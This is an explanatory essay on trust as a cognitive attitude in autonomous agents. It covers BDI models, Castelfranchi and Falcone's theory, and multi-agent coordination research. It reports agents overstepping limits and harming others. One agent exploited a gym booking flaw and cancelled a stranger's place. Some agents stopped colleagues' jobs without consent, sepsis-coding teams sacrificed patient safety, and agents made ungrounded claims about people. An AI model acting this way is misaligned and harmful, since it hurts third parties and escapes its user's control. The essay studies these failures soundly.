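# Trust as a cognitive attitude in autonomous agents, and as a basis for autonomy and collaboration with people

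## Agents, goals, reliance and trust

Researchers use trust, among other concepts, to explain how an autonomous agent works with people and other agents. An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to pursue goals. It must decide which tasks to do itself, which to delegate, and to whom. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all described the trust involved in this choice, but they disagree about what kind of thing it is. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) lists belief, attitude, intention and behaviour among the things trust has been taken to be.

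Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a person can delegate a task to an AI agent, and an AI agent can delegate one to another AI agent or to a person. Most of the literature is about people delegating to machines. But ride-hailing and logistics firms already use software to assign and sequence the work of human staff, and many AI systems now split a job among sub-agents.

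### A robot, a pallet and a colleague

Suppose a warehouse robot must get a pallet of boxes unloaded by noon, when a lorry needs the loading bay. It is 11:15. The robot can unload the pallet alone in forty minutes. A human colleague at the bay could do it in fifteen, while the robot fetches stock from the far end of the building. If the robot leaves the pallet to her and returns at 11:30 to find it untouched, it will no longer have time to finish the job by noon, and the lorry will have to wait. So the robot has to decide now whether to unload the pallet itself or rely on her to do it faster.

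The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a long-established way to describe the mind of such an agent. It began with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners, which computer scientists turned into a design for software. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) defines its three parts. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of the world, itself and other agents, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires, which many writers call goals, are the states of the world that the agent aims for. Intentions are the desires it has chosen to actively pursue, and they have to be consistent with one another even though desires may conflict. For example, the robot may want both the pallet unloaded and the distant stock fetched by noon, but it cannot intend to do both alone.

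Using words such as "belief" to describe an agent does not imply that it is conscious. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) defines a belief as whatever part of the system stores information about its surroundings and changes when new readings arrive. This can be a variable or a database.

The model runs in a loop. A belief revision function updates the agent's beliefs with new sensor readings. An option generation function then derives desires from the revised beliefs and the current intentions. A filter keeps the desires that look achievable, and these become intentions. For each intention, the agent selects a plan, usually one that a programmer wrote in advance. In the warehouse, the robot's camera detects a full pallet and a colleague nearby, which gives the robot two options: unload the pallet or leave it to her. The second option passes the filter only if the robot believes that she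 will unload it. An agent's beliefs about other agents therefore help determine which plans it can adopt.

Rao and Georgeff used air traffic control to argue that an agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. They had helped to build OASIS, an air traffic control system that was then being tested at Sydney airport. Such a system estimates arrival times, puts aircraft in order and directs pilots accordingly. The wind may change while the system is still calculating, or while the aircraft are flying to their assigned times. A system that followed classical decision theory would choose again after every change, and each new choice might be out of date by the time it was made. An ordinary program would run to the end regardless of any change. Rao and Georgeff proposed that the system store its current choice as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant happens.

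An agent's designer decides how firmly it holds to its intentions. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent gives up a commitment when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one also does so when its desires change. How firmly an agent holds to its intentions matters to anyone who depends on it. For example, a colleague who means to unload the pallet at 11:15 is of little use to the robot if she drops the plan at 11:20 for a more interesting job.

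*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) finds no consensus on a formal definition of intention, and notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, called the attempt to find one "the road to hell". It credits Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque with the idea of a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it.

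Language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions, fit the belief-desire-intention (BDI) scheme more loosely. Agiollo and Omicini treat the text in which such an agent describes the world as its beliefs. They also criticise designers for increasingly treating beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary, which in their view weakens the engineering. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) raises the question of whether a language model can believe or desire anything or merely simulates doing so. The BDI scheme can still be used to organise a system without settling that question. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), a goal becomes an intention only after a feasibility check or human approval, monitors track whether circumstances still support the intention, and explicit rules govern when the agent plans again. The difference matters in practice for trust,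 because an engineer can look up what a classical BDI robot believes about its colleague, but with a language model it may be hard to say where that belief is, or whether there is one.

### Three things that go by the name of trust

When somebody says that the robot trusts its colleague, the remark can mean three things.

Trust can mean a cognitive attitude, a decision or an act. The attitude is a state of mind made of beliefs and goals, distinct from the behaviour it leads to. For example, a robot that trusts a person to unload a pallet has the goal of getting it unloaded and expects that she can and will do it. The decision is to rely on her. Reliance means acting on a plan that works only if another agent does its part, whatever one thinks of that agent. The act is delegation, which means giving another agent a part in one's own plan. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) observe in *Trust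 Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that the attitude comes in degrees, while the decision is yes or no. The robot may expect much or little of her, but it either leaves her the pallet or keeps it. Formal work often expresses the attitude as a degree of trust, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the truster expects the trustee to bring about the goal.

Usually the attitude leads to the decision and the decision to the act. Small changes to the warehouse case pull them apart.

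An agent can trust another without deciding to rely on it or actually doing so. A robot may have the highest possible opinion of its colleague, but if a pallet holds medicine for a hospital and the robot's instructions forbid any avoidable risk of delay, it will unload the pallet itself. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for such cases with a ceiling on acceptable damage, above which an agent will not risk a loss, however unlikely the loss is and however much the agent stands to gain.

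Now suppose the pallet holds ordinary goods and the robot's battery is nearly flat. The robot has a low opinion of the colleague, who failed to unload several pallets last week, but it cannot finish the job and no one else is available, so it decides to have her unload the pallet. Before it can hand the pallet over, a supervisor calls her away to another bay. The robot has decided to rely on her without the attitude of trust, and the delegation never takes place.

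Finally, suppose the warehouse software has a fixed rule that every pallet above a certain weight goes to a person. The robot passes the pallet to her without forming any belief about her or comparing alternatives. It delegates without trust, and any trust involved was held by the people who wrote the rule. Much delegation in current AI systems works this way. Tomašev and colleagues describe the division of work among sub-agents as hard-coded and highly constrained.

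An observer who sees a pallet standing next to the colleague therefore cannot tell whether the robot trusts her. The same problem affects any experiment that infers trust from what a person or a machine does. Even careful writers can easily switch between senses of the word. Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that another can carry out a task as intended, and shortly afterwards describe it as a private threshold that the delegator sets. The degree of belief is part of the attitude, while the threshold is part of the decision, so two robots with the same belief about the colleague could act differently if their thresholds differed.

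Baratella, Amaral and colleagues reject the common philosophical view that trust is reliance plus some further ingredient. If trust included reliance, the robot with the hospital's medicine in the earlier case would not trust its colleague at all, despite its good opinion of her. A defender of the view can reply that the robot merely judges her trustworthy, and that trust begins when something depends on her. This reply is consistent, but it leaves the robot's attitude without a name of its own, and an agent needs that attitude before it can make a reasoned decision about whether to rely on someone.

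### Willingness to be vulnerable

Later authors most often return to a definition from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will perform a particular action that matters to the truster, and must hold whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party.

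Vulnerability means that the truster has something to lose. Mayer and colleagues use it to distinguish trust from cooperation, predictability and risk-taking in general. An employee may cooperate with a co-worker he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any foul play. He sees no risk to himself, so he is cooperating without trust. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but that makes nobody more willing to bring him bad news. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it, because trust in this sense requires an identifiable other party that the truster perceives as acting with a will of its own.

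The clause about monitoring also matters in the warehouse. If the pallet had arrived at 10:30, the robot could have left it to the colleague, checked at 11:00 and still finished the work alone. It would have had little to lose and little need for trust, but at 11:15 it doesn't have that fallback.

On this view, the risk lies in acting on trust, not in trust itself. Mayer and colleagues call such action "risk taking in relationship", such as a supervisor letting an employee handle an important account. They propose that a truster judges the risk in the situation, leaving aside its opinion of the other party, and acts if its trust in that party is greater than the risk. This describes the medicine case well, where the robot's trust in its colleague has not fallen but the risk has risen.

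Trust depends on how the truster sees the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a specific domain, so a good analyst may still be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any self-interest, and integrity is adherence to principles that the truster accepts. The truster's general propensity to trust also matters, most of all before it knows anything about the trustee. The outcome of each act of trust changes how the truster sees the three qualities next time.

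Not all of this applies to a robot. It can estimate the colleague's ability from records of past pallets. Benevolence is harder to apply, because she may not care about the robot either way and unload the pallet only because it is her job. The robot has to predict whether she will unload it. Trust also has to be measured differently. Mayer and colleagues recommend a survey to find out how willing a person is to be vulnerable, separately from what that person does. A survey is no use with a warehouse robot, but its builders can inspect the beliefs and thresholds in its program, if it has any.

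### The machine as truster and the machine as trustee

The truster is the agent that trusts another, the trustee, with a task. So far the robot has been the truster. The roles reverse when the colleague goes to lunch and has to decide whether the robot can safely finish unloading a pallet of glassware.

A machine needs different properties to trust than to be trusted. For Castelfranchi and Falcone, only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, because an agent without goals cannot be disappointed, but the trustee need not have a mind. Mayer and colleagues require the truster to perceive a will in the trustee, whether or not it has one. Their definition therefore covers the colleague's attitude if she regards the robot as a helper that makes choices, but not if she regards the same robot as she would a forklift.

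When the machine is the trustee, the typical worry is that people expect too much of it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a fatal Tesla crash, which they attribute to the driver's over-reliance on the car's autopilot. Language-model agents add a difficulty because they act on vague instructions, which leave them wide discretion in how to carry out a task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) treats delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, so it examines whether agents use that authority as their users expect.

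When the machine is the truster, its designers have to give it a model of the people around it and a model of itself. Tomašev and colleagues note that a delegator may decide to do the task itself, so it has to know its own abilities as well as the other's. A robot that believes it needs forty minutes when it needs sixty will keep pallets it should have handed over, however accurate its view of the colleague. Its mistakes also affect her, since a pallet left in the wrong place at the wrong time can get in the way of her work. Researchers call this kind of effect on another's goals interference.

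Suppose a robot needs a bay clear at noon and relies on a colleague to unload the pallets. On Castelfranchi and Falcone's cognitive view, the robot's trust in her is a set of beliefs about her ability and will, held in relation to that goal. Others, in line with a definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, treat its trust as a probability that she will unload the pallets, which it can learn from how often she has done so before. Researchers who study how people use automation focus instead on the colleague's trust, which the robot can estimate from her behaviour and try to keep at the right level. In *What is the model of trust for multi-agent systems?*, Durante (2010) contrasts the cognitive view with one on which neither the robot nor the colleague can trust the other, because trust requires a human relationship and machines allow only reliance.

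## Harmful interference and what joint work requires

A robot that unloads pallets quickly and never drops a box can still endanger or hinder others. It may leave the empty pallet across a fire door, or take the only free trolley a minute before a colleague needs it. Whether an agent is safe to work beside depends on its skill at its own task, but also on who else is there, what they are trying to do, and whether the agent takes this into account.

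### Help and hindrance in a common world

Cristiano Castelfranchi, who developed the cognitive view of trust with Falcone, set out a theory of interference between agents in *Modelling Social Action for AI Agents* (1998). It starts from the fact that agents act in a shared world, so what one does changes the conditions in which the others pursue their goals. Interference is positive when it makes another agent's goal easier to reach or keep, and negative when it threatens that goal. It can happen without either agent knowing about it.

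Dependence arises because agents differ in what they can do. One agent depends on another when it has a goal that it cannot achieve alone but the other can bring about. At 11:15 the warehouse robot could still unload the pallet by itself, so it needed its colleague's help only to finish sooner. By 11:30 it no longer could, so it depended on her to get the pallet unloaded. Two agents that need each other for the same goal have a reason to cooperate. If each needs the other for a different goal, they have a reason to exchange favours. If their goals cannot both be achieved, or both require the same trolley, they are in conflict.

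How agents respond to interference depends on what they believe about each other. An agent that foresees a clash can change its own plan or try to change the other's. It can also adopt the other's goal, which means pursuing the goal because the other has it. It may do this out of goodwill, in hope of a return, or because the two share a larger aim. A robot that leaves the trolley for its colleague has adopted her goal, which it could not have done without a belief about what she wanted. An agent with no such beliefs avoids harming people only by luck, or because its designer foresaw the harmful act and ruled it out. Greater skill increases the risk, because the agent can then change more of the world that others are using.

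### Electric Elves

In the early 2000s, a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe the system, Electric Elves, which they built and used themselves. Each Friday acted for one person. It rescheduled meetings when that person was running late, put people forward to give presentations, ordered lunch and exchanged messages with the other Fridays.

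The difficulty was knowing when to decide alone and when to ask the user. In the first version, whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts and asked its user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees (branching sequences of tests), one to choose the action and one to choose whether to consult the user. Early trials went well. But when Friday had learned to ask and the user did not reply, it waited indefinitely, and the other people in the meeting room did not know whether he was coming.

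The designers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. When they ran this version around the clock, Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because time ran out and it chose badly. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give. Another Friday postponed a meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time.

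Friday was correctly applying a rule it had learned when it made the fifty postponements. The rule captured what Friday's user would do but left out the nuisance to everyone else. STEAM, the framework that coordinated the team, even included the constraint that people attending a meeting should arrive at the same time. But Friday did not represent the burden on the others of breaking that constraint, or of waiting to learn whether it would hold.

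Scerri and colleagues fixed this by valuing a decision made at time *t* at *EQ*(*t*) − *W*(*t*), where *EQ* is the expected quality of the decision and *W* is the harm the delay has done to the team so far. Friday also estimated how likely its user was to reply by any given moment. It could postpone the meeting, which carried a fixed penalty but reduced the harm from further waiting. It then compared whole sequences of steps, such as asking, postponing, asking again and finally acting alone.

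Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user's answer is worth 10 and Friday's own guess is worth only 2 on average, because a wrong cancellation does so much damage. Keeping a roomful of people waiting for five minutes subtracts 3, and the user replies within that time in six cases out of ten. Asking, then guessing if there is no reply, is worth 0.6 × (10 − 3) + 0.4 × (2 − 3), or 3.8. Now suppose one early postponement subtracts 1, spares everyone the wait and raises the chance of a reply to nine in ten. Postponing is then worth 0.9 × (10 − 1) + 0.1 × (2 − 1), or 8.2. Fifty postponements would subtract 50, so Friday would never make that many if it planned ahead.

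The revised Fridays made many thousands of decisions over several months. Scerri and colleagues, who built the system and were assessing its use in their own office, judged those decisions consistently sensible. Users still wanted to forbid certain actions outright, and the designers gave them a way to do it.

### A stranger on a waiting list

Friday worked for a group whose members were all in the system, but an agent that books things on the open internet also affects people nobody has told it about.

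In April 2026 a man in Melbourne who works in AI asked an agent to book his gym classes. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, gives his account. He was using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks online, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent had already handled his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. It booked him into classes months ahead, which the gym's rules did not allow. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him up. It found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the list, and reported that he was now third.

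The user asked the agent to put the person back, but it could not. The person would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*, and nothing suggests anyone told them why they had lost their place. The user then had the agent report the flaw.

The story rests on his word. He has since deleted his blog post about it and declined a BBC interview, and press accounts differ on details. IBTimes UK reports that he took first place, while the agent's message, as quoted by SigmaLive, puts him third.

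If the account is right, the agent understood the booking system very well. It knew the list, its user's position on it, and that a check was missing. But its message mentioned the other person only as the occupant of position 1, not as somebody who wanted the same class. The agent also didn't establish whether it could reverse the cancellation before making it, and because it ran its test on a live reservation, the test was a real cancellation.

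The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) similarly reports that in dozens of incidents people set the goal and agents improvised the means. Both descriptions are apt, but they take the user's perspective. On Castelfranchi's account, the removal would have been negative interference even if the user had been delighted with it. A less capable agent would only have told the user that he was fourth, and an agent's faithfulness to its user does not protect the other people in the queue.

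### Capable agents that do worse together

One anecdote cannot show how common such trouble is. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users' requests compete for something they share. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users, with a team of separate agents, one per user, that can message each other. They chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that a gap between the two arrangements would reflect coordination and not competence. The table gives their results in three settings, for Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

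| What the users share | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| A queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best feasible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A full clinic calendar, with the facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85%, 60% | 70%, 45% |

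In a fourth setting, agents filled a shared food order or booked lodgings for a group, and one user had made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the team did.

With the computing budget, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models interfered openly, stopping or shrinking colleagues' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. An agent can therefore raise the group's total while wrecking one member's goal, and a designer who looks only at the total will miss the harm.

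More communication did not solve the problem by itself. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often when their agents could not message each other (81.0% against 69.5%), although the agents could still read shared patient notes. When messaging teams failed patients whose facts were scattered, the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts by its last action 57% of the time but still did not book the visit.

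Since these agents served different people, divided loyalties might explain some of the loss. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving every agent the same goals. In one task, a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which averages $1,445 a patient even if everyone else is discharged. The experiment therefore measured which target the agents sacrificed.

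Teams sacrificed the patients more often than single agents did. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the program's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower with a team than with a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the two weakest. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's behavior alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in a team on another task.

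Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program, noticed the danger to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points above the team, but accounting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. They explained much less of the gap in the news task. In the sepsis teams, each programmer relied on someone else to check the whole system, without necessarily trusting anyone to do it.

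### Joint commitment

By then, theorists had spent decades asking what joint work requires beyond individual skill. In *Teamwork* (1991), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque used the example of a convoy, in which a driver who turns off owes the other an explanation, whereas two drivers who merely happen to be following the same road at the same speed owe each other none.

They built joint commitment by extending their idea of a persistent goal from one agent to several. Partners jointly committed to a result meet three conditions. First, they mutually believe that the result has not yet come about, meaning that each believes it, believes that the others do, and so on. Second, they mutually believe that they all want it. Third, each partner keeps working towards the result until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer worth having. A partner who has privately concluded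 that the work is over instead makes it a goal to let the others know, which is the source of the duty to inform.

Suppose the colleague has agreed to unload the pallet and a supervisor calls her away at 11:20. If unloading it is only her own goal, she may drop the goal once she sees that she can't achieve it. Under a joint commitment, she also has to tell the robot, and a message at 11:20 leaves it the forty minutes it needs. This duty prevents partners from waiting for work that nobody is doing, as the people in the Electric Elves meeting room did.

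STEAM drew on this theory, but the failures still happened. The Fridays owed this duty to one another, but a user who ignored his assistant's question had made no commitment to it. A joint commitment also does not protect outsiders. The agent in Melbourne had no partner at the gym, so under the theory it owed no one there a message.

The commitment also requires trust. When the robot is at the far end of the building and hears nothing from the colleague, it infers that she is still unloading. That inference is sound only if the robot already believes that she would tell it if she had stopped. Cohen and Levesque include such beliefs in the definition but leave open how an agent should form them about a particular partner.

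### Shared plans

Partners who are committed to a result can still leave work undone because each thinks the other is doing it. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus addressed this in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996). In their account, a group with a complete shared plan mutually believes that one recipe, or set of steps, would produce the result. For each step, a member or subgroup must intend to do it and have a plan for doing it. The others must believe that this member or subgroup can carry out the step, though they need not know how. Most groups start with only part of this in place, so their plan must include filling the gaps.

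Grosz and Kraus also separate intending to do something from intending that something happen. The robot intends to fetch the distant stock. It also intends that its colleague unload the pallet, although it will not do the unloading itself. This second kind of intention still constrains the robot, which must not take the trolley she needs and should help if she has difficulty. Such intentions make avoiding negative interference part of the plan, at least among those who share it.

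The sepsis teams illustrate the missing step. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each part an owner, but no one was responsible for whether the assembled program was safe. Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program did not reliably close it either. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone before dividing the work. Together, these changes brought the sepsis teams up to the level of a single agent. In the news task, they brought teams within a few points of that level for every model but one. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude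 models, so other model families may respond differently.

A leader is sometimes unnecessary if the recipe is common knowledge. In the release queue of Paliskara and colleagues, leaderless teams merged 19% to 49% of pairs of changes in order of value, while the coordinator did so for 97% or more. Teams reached 97% of the best feasible value when a lead announced which change to drop and every agent was given the priority order. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

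Many current systems leave this structure out. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that connecting agents and tools does not settle who is responsible for a subtask, which commitments are shared or how the plan should change when somebody cannot do their part. They want systems to record outstanding commitments, so that a failure leads to renewed coordination and not just another call to the model.

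In a shared plan, each participant must trust the others to do their steps. For example, a robot must believe that its colleague can and will unload the pallet, which is trust in the cognitive sense. Without that belief, the robot may have a list of assignments, but it doesn't have a shared plan in Grosz and Kraus's sense.

### Observable, predictable and directable partners

Theories of joint commitments and shared plans describe what partners must have in mind. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues asked what engineers must build so that people and robots can manage their dependence on each other. They go through a task step by step and identify who could do each step, who could assist, and what each would need from the other. This analysis yields three requirements. A partner is observable if others can see the relevant parts of its state and of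 what it knows about the task. It is predictable if others can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. It is directable if others can influence what it does, from giving it a hint to stopping it.

In the group orders of Paliskara and colleagues, agents often confirmed without seeing what their partners had sent. Somebody had sent the special request to the confirming agent in 94% to 99% of the completed team orders and bookings, but in only 47% to 67% did that agent have the request in front of it when it confirmed. When the request was missing, the agent honoured it far less often. The researchers then reran failed cases with a check that blocked confirmation until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams kept the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when nothing had changed. Giving one agent the sole right to confirm made little difference, at 47%.

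Predictability would have helped the users whose jobs other agents stopped without warning, because they could have planned around the takeover. Directability was missing in the gym case. The user could give the agent instructions, but he learned what it had done too late to intervene. The Indian Express cites guidance, co-written by the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni, that says users can keep control by editing, pausing, stopping and reversing an agent's actions. Of these, only a pause before the cancellation would have saved the stranger's place, and only if the user had then refused. ASD also recommends human approval where an agent's actions may affect other people.

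These requirements reduce the trust that joint work needs but don't eliminate it. A partner who can look and intervene has less to lose if they are wrong, but an order to stop is useful only if the agent obeys it, and a status report only if it is true. A colleague who reads on the robot's display that the glassware is safely stacked still has to decide whether to believe it. In the group orders, a language model acting as judge found that at least one agent made a claim about a person without grounds in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs.

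## Trust as beliefs about ability and will

Castelfranchi and Falcone, at the Italian National Research Council in Rome, built a theory of what partners in joint work have to believe about each other. They presented it in *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems) in 1998. In a paper published in 2000, they defended it against economists who treat trust as a probability, and they developed it at length in their book *Trust Theory* (2010).

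Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote the book partly because they found the existing definitions of trust muddled. Sandro Castaldo had counted 273 different terms in 72 definitions from management, marketing, psychology and sociology. Castelfranchi and Falcone's own theory begins with what the truster wants, which they complain such definitions often omit or leave unstated.

### Why only an agent with goals can trust

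Trust in this theory relates a truster, a trustee, a task, the truster's goal and the circumstances. The warehouse robot trusts its colleague to unload a pallet at the bay on a busy morning because its goal is to have the bay clear by noon.

Trust requires a goal as well as a prediction. Suppose the robot learns that the lorry is not coming. It may still predict just as confidently that she will unload the pallet, but it no longer trusts her to do so, because none of its goals depends on her any more. If an inspector needed to see the pallet fully loaded, the same prediction would be bad news. A program that only predicts what people will do, and has no goals, therefore does not trust anyone.

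The trustee needs much less, and in the book it can be anything whose behaviour has effects, such as a forklift. The 1998 paper treats reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of trust and builds up to trust that rests on morality and reputation. Castelfranchi and Falcone still applied the concept to instruments and technologies in *Trust* (2020), a handbook chapter. To trust the forklift, the robot needs to believe that it can lift the pallet and that it will start. If the trustee is a colleague, the second belief is about what she intends.

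Other theorists define trust more narrowly. In 1958, the psychologist Morton Deutsch defined it as arising only when the truster stands to lose more than it could gain. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that this excludes most everyday trust for no benefit, since even a small risk calls for some trust, though a larger one calls for more. They also reject a definition by Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta, in which the act of trusting must give the trustee a selfish reason to let the truster down. The colleague may want the bay clear as much as the robot does, or welcome a chance to show how fast she is. If trust required a temptation to cheat, partners with a common goal could not trust each other, even though each relies on the other's work.

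The book also describes a passive kind of trust that involves no delegation. For example, a robot driving past its colleague trusts her not to interfere with its goals. It expects her not to step into its path, so it does not slow down to watch her.

### The seven beliefs

The 2000 paper lists seven beliefs that make up trust in another agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat two of them, competence and disposition, as the core of trust. The competence belief is that the trustee can produce the result, so the robot must believe its colleague is strong enough for these boxes and knows how to stack them. The disposition belief is that the trustee will do it.

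The dependence belief is about the truster's own situation. It can be strong, when the robot believes it needs her, or weak, when it believes only that it will do better with her help. At 11:15 the robot's dependence is weak. If it saw no advantage in her help, it would still have a good opinion of her but would have no reason to act on that opinion.

The fulfilment belief is that the goal will come about, in this case thanks to her. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this trust *that* something will happen, as distinct from trust *in* someone. The robot can have the first kind of trust without the second. For example, it may expect a clear bay at noon because the bay is always clear then, without knowing who clears it.

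The remaining three beliefs apply only when the trustee has a mind. The robot must believe that she has decided to unload the pallet (willingness), that she will not change her mind halfway (persistence), and that she knows she can do it (self-confidence). On self-confidence, they write that "it is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself".

Some of the beliefs on this list depend on others. Willingness and persistence are what disposition means for an agent that forms intentions. They closely match the BDI model, in which an agent may adopt an intention and later drop it, so a truster has to consider both whether the agent will form the intention and whether it will keep it. The truster infers fulfilment from the other beliefs and its view of the circumstances. Self-confidence seems to matter mainly through its effect on willingness, because an agent that thinks a task is beyond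 it will usually not form the intention. A colleague who doubts herself but always tries, and usually succeeds, would still be reliable.

The trustee's self-confidence is a practical problem with language-model agents, because they can easily say they are able to do something. Mirsky and colleagues suggest tying an agent's statements of confidence to evidence about the particular task and to its demonstrated performance. They add that how an agent expresses uncertainty can change how much people rely on it.

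Few people go through seven beliefs before they ask a colleague for help. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply in the book that the list describes an ideal case, and that much real trust is routine or simply felt. They argue that the same ingredients are present in those forms, tacitly or potentially, and play the same role. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, since an observer who finds no explicit belief can always suppose a tacit one. Such a belief is harder to suppose in a machine. The robot that passes every heavy pallet to its colleague under a fixed rule has no stored information about that colleague, so its behaviour gives no reason to credit it with even tacit trust.

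### Keeping ability and will apart

Later researchers have mostly adopted the division between competence and willingness. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot study, uses Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory as its framework partly because of this division. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) compares five theories of human trust and marks theirs as the only one that includes willingness, meaning the trustee's willingness to do the task. Mayer and colleagues also define trust as a willingness, but they mean the truster's willingness to be vulnerable. Their older model partly covers the trustee's willingness through benevolence and integrity, which are reasons to expect that the trustee will not let the truster down.

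The division between ability and will is useful when trust passes from one agent to another. Suppose a second robot reports that the colleague always unloads its pallets on time. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi examine when the first robot may rely on such a report. It has to believe the second robot is a good judge of the task. A patient who trusts her doctor's medical skill has no reason to adopt the doctor's opinion of a mechanic, because the doctor may know nothing about cars and not notice being overcharged.

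Even if the second robot is a good judge, the first robot may learn more from its report about the colleague's ability than about her will. Her skill with boxes is much the same whoever asks, but she may unload the second robot's pallets only in return for the stock it brings her. If she unloads pallets for everybody because it is her job, she would be willing to help the first robot too. Falcone and Castelfranchi find the same difficulty when a trustee delegates part of its task. John may trust Mary to organise a conference, and Mary may trust Peter to run the registration, but Peter may work hard only for Mary. Mary may also be ready to step in if Peter falls short, which John could not do.

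### Internal and external trust

A willing expert can still fail because of outside circumstances, such as a broken lift. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore separate internal trust, which concerns the trustee's ability and will, from external trust, which concerns opportunities, resources, obstacles and interference from others.

The same overall chance of success can arise from different situations. Suppose the robot puts the chance that its colleague does her part at 0.95, but the lift is unreliable, so the chance that conditions allow the job is only 0.65. The product is about 0.62. On another day the lift works almost perfectly but the person at the bay is a careless newcomer, so the two figures are swapped. The product is the same, but the remedy is now to train the newcomer rather than repair the lift. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that some agents would rely on the expert with the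 bad lift and not on the newcomer with the good one, or the reverse, even though the odds are equal. Whether such a preference is reasonable is part of the dispute over trust and probability.

The distinction also affects how an agent should learn. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue in *Trust Dynamics* that success does not always raise trust and failure does not always lower it, because the truster has to interpret what caused the outcome. If the pallet is still full at noon because the lift broke, the robot has learned more about the lift than about its colleague. If three other people helped her finish on time, the success is weak evidence that she could have done it alone.

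Internal and external trust can make up for each other. The robot can rely on a person it expects less of if the bay is safe and well equipped, and it can accept worse conditions and less supervision if the person is excellent. Castelfranchi and Falcone use this to argue that guarantees and surveillance change what the truster has to trust rather than replace trust. Their argument is relevant to how closely an agent should monitor those it relies on.

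### Putting a number on trust

The 2000 paper derives the degree of trust from how strongly the truster holds its beliefs. Leaving out the symbols for truster, task and goal, the formula is:

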